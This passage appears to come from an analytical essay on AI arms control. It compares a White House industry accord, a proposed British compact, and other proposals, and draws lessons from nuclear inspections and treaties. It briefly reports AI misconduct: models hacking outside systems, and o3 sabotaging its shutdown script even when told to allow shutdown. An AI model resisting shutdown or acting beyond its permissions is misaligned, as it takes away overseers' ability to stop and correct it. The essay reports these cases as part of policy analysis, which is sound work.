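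Speed is another point in the government's favour. Six companies could agree on audits quickly, while Congress was deadlocked and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technology had made its earlier AI recommendations obsolete. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord a positive step in many ways but notes that it leaves other questions open. The accord itself says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

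Self-regulation has worked elsewhere when companies faced consequences for poor performance. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades their plants. Poor grades can raise a plant's insurance costs, and a federal regulator can shut it down. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) likewise concludes that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight.

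The Federal Trade Commission may already be able to supply some of the missing enforcement. It can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a company that advertised its compliance while ignoring the accord might face a case. Trump did not mention the commission when he listed the agencies that would respond. Nvidia could do more than any of these agencies by refusing to supply chips to a company that failed its audits, but the accord has no provision for this.

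On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The fourth layer matters because executives can easily ignore a safety team that can only warn them. A board committee that received the same warnings could overrule the executives if its members were willing to delay a profitable product.

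### Britain's Manchester Compact

The British Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November 2026 that Britain would seek an international "Manchester Compact" on AI during its 2027 G20 presidency. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The compact would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

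Negotiators would need to turn the goal of keeping humans in control into a testable threshold. Otherwise, a company whose engineers approve thousands of AI decisions a day without reading them could say that humans were in control. A rule might require that people be able to stop a system within a certain time, or forbid companies from letting AI change its own training without a person's review. "Independent checks" is also vague, and could mean anything from a published audit to foreign inspectors in a data centre.

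The G20 is a promising place to start because it includes the United States, China and the European Union, which together have most of the world's AI computing power. Some smaller places that matter for chips are missing: the Netherlands takes part through the EU, but Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia are not members. The G20 works by consensus, so the United States or China could block any firm commitment. Its declarations are not legally binding, so either country could also sign a commitment and ignore it.

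Those weaknesses would be serious in a cap on training, but they matter less for an agreement to disclose incidents. A government can use another country's warning even if nobody punishes the countries that stay silent. But if Britain presents the compact as proof that humans will remain in control, readers should expect the same evidence and penalties as for any other limit.

The table shows how the five compare. A dash means that the element is not needed for the document's purpose.

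| | Purpose | Threshold | Verification | Enforcement | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | Stop progress towards superintelligence | Monitoring above 10²² FLOP, ban above 10²⁴ | Chip tracking, inspections, interviews | Sanctions, up to disrupting development | US and China first, then all countries; no members yet |
| OpenAI's proposal | Limit AI's ability relative to people's | Perplexity suggested, no number | Not specified | Not specified | All frontier companies invited |
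| US–China channel and dialogue | Communicate about risks and incidents | – | – | – | The two leading AI powers |
| White House accord | Make companies control their own models | Models must not hack; no limit on ability | Internal and outside audits, reported to the board | None beyond existing law | Six American companies |
| Manchester Compact | Keep humans in control | Principle only | Independent checks, undefined | None announced | G20 countries, if they agree |

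## Do partial measures create a false sense of security?

Critics of arms control argue that a partial agreement can be worse than none. It does harm if the precautions it displaces are worth more than the protection it gives. This could happen in several ways:

- People who feel protected relax their vigilance and spend less on defences and intelligence.
- Voters and politicians treat the problem as solved, which reduces the pressure for stronger rules.
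- A cheat gains an advantage while the honest parties hold back.
- Developers move the dangerous activity to places or methods that the agreement does not cover, where fewer people are looking.

Partial measures relax vigilance and reduce pressure only if they create false assurance, but a country that cheats can gain an advantage even if nobody is fooled. For example, the United States stayed in the INF Treaty for five years after announcing that Russia was breaking it.

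### The same agreement with and without other precautions

Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that someone starts a dangerous secret AI project. A country's precautions, such as intelligence work, export controls and computer security, stop 60% of such projects before they do harm. The yearly risk of harm is therefore 0.20 × 0.40, or 8%. The country then joins a weak agreement that deters a quarter of these projects.

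| | Chance of a project | Share that precautions stop | Yearly risk of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 20% | 60% | 8% |
| Weak agreement, precautions kept | 15% | 60% | 6% |
| Weak agreement, precautions lapse | 15% | 40% | 9% |
| Strong agreement, precautions lapse | 8% | 40% | 4.8% |

The weak agreement lowers the risk if the country keeps up its precautions and raises it if they lapse. In general, let *a* be the fraction of projects that the agreement discourages, and let *s* and *s′* be the fractions that get past the other precautions before and after the country signs. The agreement raises the risk if

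(1 − *a*) × *s′* > *s*.

Here the weak agreement does harm once the precautions stop fewer than about 47% of projects. If they had originally stopped 90%, a fall to below 87% would be enough. A weak agreement can therefore do harm after a smaller decline in precautions where those precautions were already good.

Letting precautions lapse can be reasonable, since one of Schelling and Halperin's aims for arms control was to make military preparations cheaper. With the strong agreement in the table, the country could abandon its other precautions, save their cost, and face the same 8% risk as before. Critics therefore have to show that precautions lapsed further than the agreement justified.

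### Iraq's declared nuclear material

Iraq ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and accepted IAEA inspections. In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, because it did not trust those inspections to keep Iraq from making a bomb. Iraq then built a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Its main method used magnets to separate out the lighter uranium-235. The United States had used this method during the Second World War and later abandoned it as inefficient, and Western analysts were not looking for it.

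IAEA inspectors continued to visit the Tuwaitha research centre, usually about twice a year. They counted the reactor fuel in the buildings Iraq had declared and found it all there. In other buildings at Tuwaitha, Iraqi scientists worked on enrichment and separated a few grams of plutonium. Iraq was also building much larger, undeclared enrichment plants at Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat.

The inspectors had no routine right to see any of this. Under the standard agreement of the time, a state declared its nuclear material, and inspectors checked at agreed points that none was missing. A state normally did not have to describe a new plant until about six months before bringing nuclear material into it, so it could lawfully build one without telling the IAEA. The agency could request a special inspection elsewhere, but it had never used this power to visit an undeclared site. It had no satellites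 of its own and received little intelligence from its members.

In 1990 a senior IAEA official called Iraq's cooperation exemplary, which fairly described its handling of the declared nuclear fuel. After invading Kuwait that August, Iraq started a crash programme to make a single bomb from this highly enriched fuel, hoping to process it between inspections. Inspectors checked the fuel in November and found nothing missing. Bombing stopped the work after the Gulf War began in January 1991.

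After its defeat, Iraq had to accept much more intrusive inspections. In June 1991 inspectors photographed lorries carrying enrichment equipment away from a site near Fallujah while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted the enrichment programme in July.

The clean inspection reports gave false assurance to anyone who took them to mean that Iraq had no weapons programme. They probably also made it easier for Iraq to buy machine tools and electronics from Western companies. It is harder to show that the inspections did more harm than good. For years they made Iraq leave its reactor fuel alone and spend heavily on a more difficult route to a bomb. It is also unclear which precautions the inspections displaced. Israel had never relied on them, and American intelligence agencies suspected that Iraq wanted a bomb but missed most of the plants that inspectors had missed.

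The IAEA's board responded in May 1997 by approving the Additional Protocol, which is voluntary. States that accept it must declare their uranium mines, their factories for centrifuge parts, enrichment research that uses no nuclear material, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit any of those buildings with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site. They can also wipe surfaces and test the cloths for uranium particles.

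These powers would probably have exposed the secret work at Tuwaitha. Tarmiya would have been harder to find, because the protocol lets inspectors ask to take samples at undeclared places, but they need some reason to choose one. An AI agreement would have the same gap if inspectors could visit only the data centres that a state had declared.

### Whether treaties lulled the United States

Some critics think democracies are especially vulnerable to false assurance. Richard Perle, a defence official under Ronald Reagan, argued in 1983 that voters will make sacrifices for defence only if they feel endangered. American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament* quotes his complaint that any impression of cooperation with Moscow would "diminish the sense of apprehension".

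The US Joint Chiefs of Staff had a similar worry about the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963. Their chairman, Maxwell Taylor, told the Senate that their most serious reservations concerned "a euphoria in the West" that would eventually reduce its vigilance. According to Michael Krepon's *Lulling and Stifling* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014), the chiefs recommended safeguards, the Senate insisted on them, and the United States then carried out more than 700 underground tests.

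Sean Lynn-Jones examined whether arms control creates a false sense of security in "Lulling and Stimulating Effects of Arms Control", a chapter in Carnesale and Haass's *Superpower Arms Control* (1987). As the title implies, an agreement might make a country neglect its defences or spend more on them. The *Foreign Affairs* review said the book's evidence did not show that agreements had lulled the United States into spending less on defence, "quite the contrary". The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which commissioned the book, had an obvious interest in that answer, but the book also described arms control's achievements as meagre, according to the review in "Arms Control and German Fears" (*Los Angeles Times*, 1987).

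Spending can rise partly because a president who needs sceptical senators' votes to ratify a treaty can promise them more money for weapons. *Ratification Premium*, which compares four treaties, finds that Republican presidents won ratification easily while Democrats had to make substantial concessions. Jimmy Carter came close to winning approval for SALT II, the 1979 successor to SALT I, by agreeing to spend more on defence. Barack Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex while seeking approval for New START.

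This evidence is only partly reassuring. Extra weapons show that an agreement did not make a government complacent, but they can also cancel some of what the agreement achieved. A treaty's effect on spending is also difficult to separate from the effects of other events. The Arms Control Association's *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization* questions how strongly spending and arms control were linked. American military spending fell in the years after SALT I, but mainly because the Vietnam War was ending.

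*Overselling and Underperforming* (Trachtenberg, 2021) argues that the United States often failed to modernise the nuclear forces that treaties allowed it to keep, while Moscow built more advanced ones. Much of this neglect came after the Cold War, when American leaders no longer saw Russia as a serious threat. *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026) is also highly critical of arms control, but attributes the West's large military cuts in that period to a belief that economic reform would make Russia and China more liberal and peaceful. A government that believed this might have cut its forces even without a treaty.

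Keith Payne makes a more convincing criticism in his foreword to Dodge's study. Governments that have praised an agreement in public are reluctant to admit that it is failing, so they may play down violations to protect it. Payne recommends that governments claim less for an agreement from the start.

### Nuclear tests out of sight

The Partial Test Ban Treaty provides better evidence that a partial measure can reduce the pressure for a stronger one. Fallout from nuclear tests had frightened people around the world, and the treaty largely ended that fallout by moving tests underground. The Los Angeles Times review suggests that this may have made testing more acceptable to the public. Underground testing also made it harder for each superpower to learn what the other was testing. Without the partial ban, the 1963 negotiations might have produced nothing, but governments took another 33 years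 to agree on a complete ban, which is still not in force.

One contributor to Carnesale and Haass's book compared SALT to squeezing a balloon, which then bulges somewhere else, because its limits on missiles encouraged the United States and the Soviet Union to add warheads. Similarly, if a cap on AI training led developers to use more computation to run their models, officials who looked only at training runs would overestimate how much the cap had achieved.

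### A rival that exploits the treaty

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, expect China to use an AI treaty to gain an advantage, because American law would make American companies comply while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. They add that China is behind in the best models and in the chips needed to run them, so slowing everyone else down would help it catch up. Dodge and Hochberg think verification would be almost impossible, because people can use the same model for legal work and for cyberattacks without any change an inspector could see. They would rather the United States deny China chips, chipmaking tools and cloud computing, and develop its own AI as fast as possible.

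The difference between the two legal systems is a good reason to reject a treaty that relies on each government's word, but a weaker reason to reject one with inspectors. The Soviet Union ran its huge biological weapons programme under a convention without inspectors, and the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile 13 years after INF inspections had ended. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles during those inspections.

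Accusations of cheating can also be unreliable. Reagan's White House alleged seven Soviet violations of arms agreements in 1984, 13 in 1985 and 18 in 1986. American Foreign Relations cites a 1988 report, directed by Gloria Duffy, that judged all but one of the allegations inaccurate, ambiguous or no longer relevant. The report also concluded that both superpowers had complied far more often than not.

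Dodge and Hochberg also cite Germany's rearmament after the First World War, which inspectors would not have prevented. Other governments knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to stop it, and enforcement of an AI treaty could fail for the same reason.

Dodge and Hochberg are right that inspectors can learn little about a model's uses from the hardware, but a cap on training does not require inspectors to know those uses. Dodge and Hochberg's own plan also depends on controlling chips, including those already in circulation, and they acknowledge that chips get past current controls. Inspectors with access to Chinese data centres could probably account for chips more easily than officials trying to enforce an embargo from outside.

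If China would gain from slowing everyone down, it would also lose something if its cheating restarted the race, so it has a reason to comply, though that reason weakens as it catches up. Racing also does little about dangers from the models themselves, which Dodge and Hochberg take seriously. They cite a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. Even when the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, o3 prevented it in seven runs.

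Dodge and Hochberg also rely on the strategist Colin Gray, who thought that meaningful arms control between hostile states was politically impossible. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* finds that governments have reached agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones. Wolfsthal (2020), in *Why Arms Control?*, writes that the verified agreements between Washington and Moscow arguably kept the nuclear arms race from getting worse. Neither argument is evidence that China would accept the inspections an AI treaty needs. If China refused them, Dodge and Hochberg's objection would be much stronger.

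### Agreements that led to stronger ones

A weak agreement can also make a better one easier to reach. *Arms Control's Enduring Worth* (Bunn, 1990) argues that formal agreements make cuts harder to reverse, and that specific limits make a reversal easier to notice in time. Formal agreements also let each government justify further cuts at home by pointing to what its rival has given up. In 1963 and 1964 the superpowers made several reciprocal gestures of restraint, but by 1990 only the ratified test ban remained. Ratification offers limited protection, however. Bunn noted that Reagan had found it politically impossible to undo the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002.

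Inspection in Europe developed in steps. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 called for governments to announce large military exercises but gave nobody the right to inspect them. The Stockholm agreement of 1986 also covered smaller exercises and allowed inspections that the host could not refuse. American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk in August 1987, and that December the two countries signed the INF Treaty, which allowed much more intrusive inspections. The earlier steps gave officials some practice, but Mikhail Gorbachev's change of policy probably mattered more.

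The Montreal Protocol on ozone is a clearer example. A 1985 agreement committed members to research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs. The 1987 protocol required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1998. In 1990 they agreed to eliminate them by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for rich countries up to 1996. The protocol had scheduled regular scientific reviews, and companies were finding substitutes faster than expected.

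Scientists can build a verification system before politicians agree on a limit. Seismologists from many countries ran three large trials of an international monitoring network between 1984 and 1995, so the negotiators of the 1996 test ban knew a good deal about what such a network could detect. A register of AI chips, or a system for reporting incidents, could give governments similar experience before they agree on a cap.

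But many partial measures never grow. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors more than 50 years after it opened for signature. AI agreements also have less time to grow. The Montreal Protocol's members were unusually quick but still took five years to agree on the 1996 date. Over five years, the threefold yearly improvement in the earlier example would cut the computation needed for a given model by a factor of 243.

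### How to judge a partial measure

Readers can ask whether an agreement states what it does not cover. The IAEA now makes the limits of its findings clear. Each year it concludes that all nuclear material in some states remained in peaceful use, but for states that have not accepted the Additional Protocol, it draws that conclusion only about the material they declared. The narrower conclusion would have been accurate about Iraq in 1990, and a careful reader would have known not to infer much more from it. METR did something similar when it disclosed Anthropic's redactions.

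It also matters whether the parties keep their other defences. Jervis quotes Schelling and Halperin's conclusion that arms control need not be an alternative to "a military policy properly conceived". For AI, this means continuing to fix security flaws, protect power grids and gather intelligence after signing. These precautions do not weaken a cap on training, whereas the 700 underground tests allowed the nuclear arms race to continue. Dodge recommends a Red Team, a group of officials who would look for mistaken assumptions in American arms control. Supporters of arms control have as much reason as critics to want such a group, which could also watch for precautions that lapse after a treaty takes effect.

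Finally, an agreement should set a deadline for adding its missing parts and specify what happens if the parties miss it. SALT I's limit on missile launchers was due to expire after five years, which pushed both governments to negotiate a successor, though the Senate never approved it. The White House accord sets no deadline for turning its voluntary measures into law.
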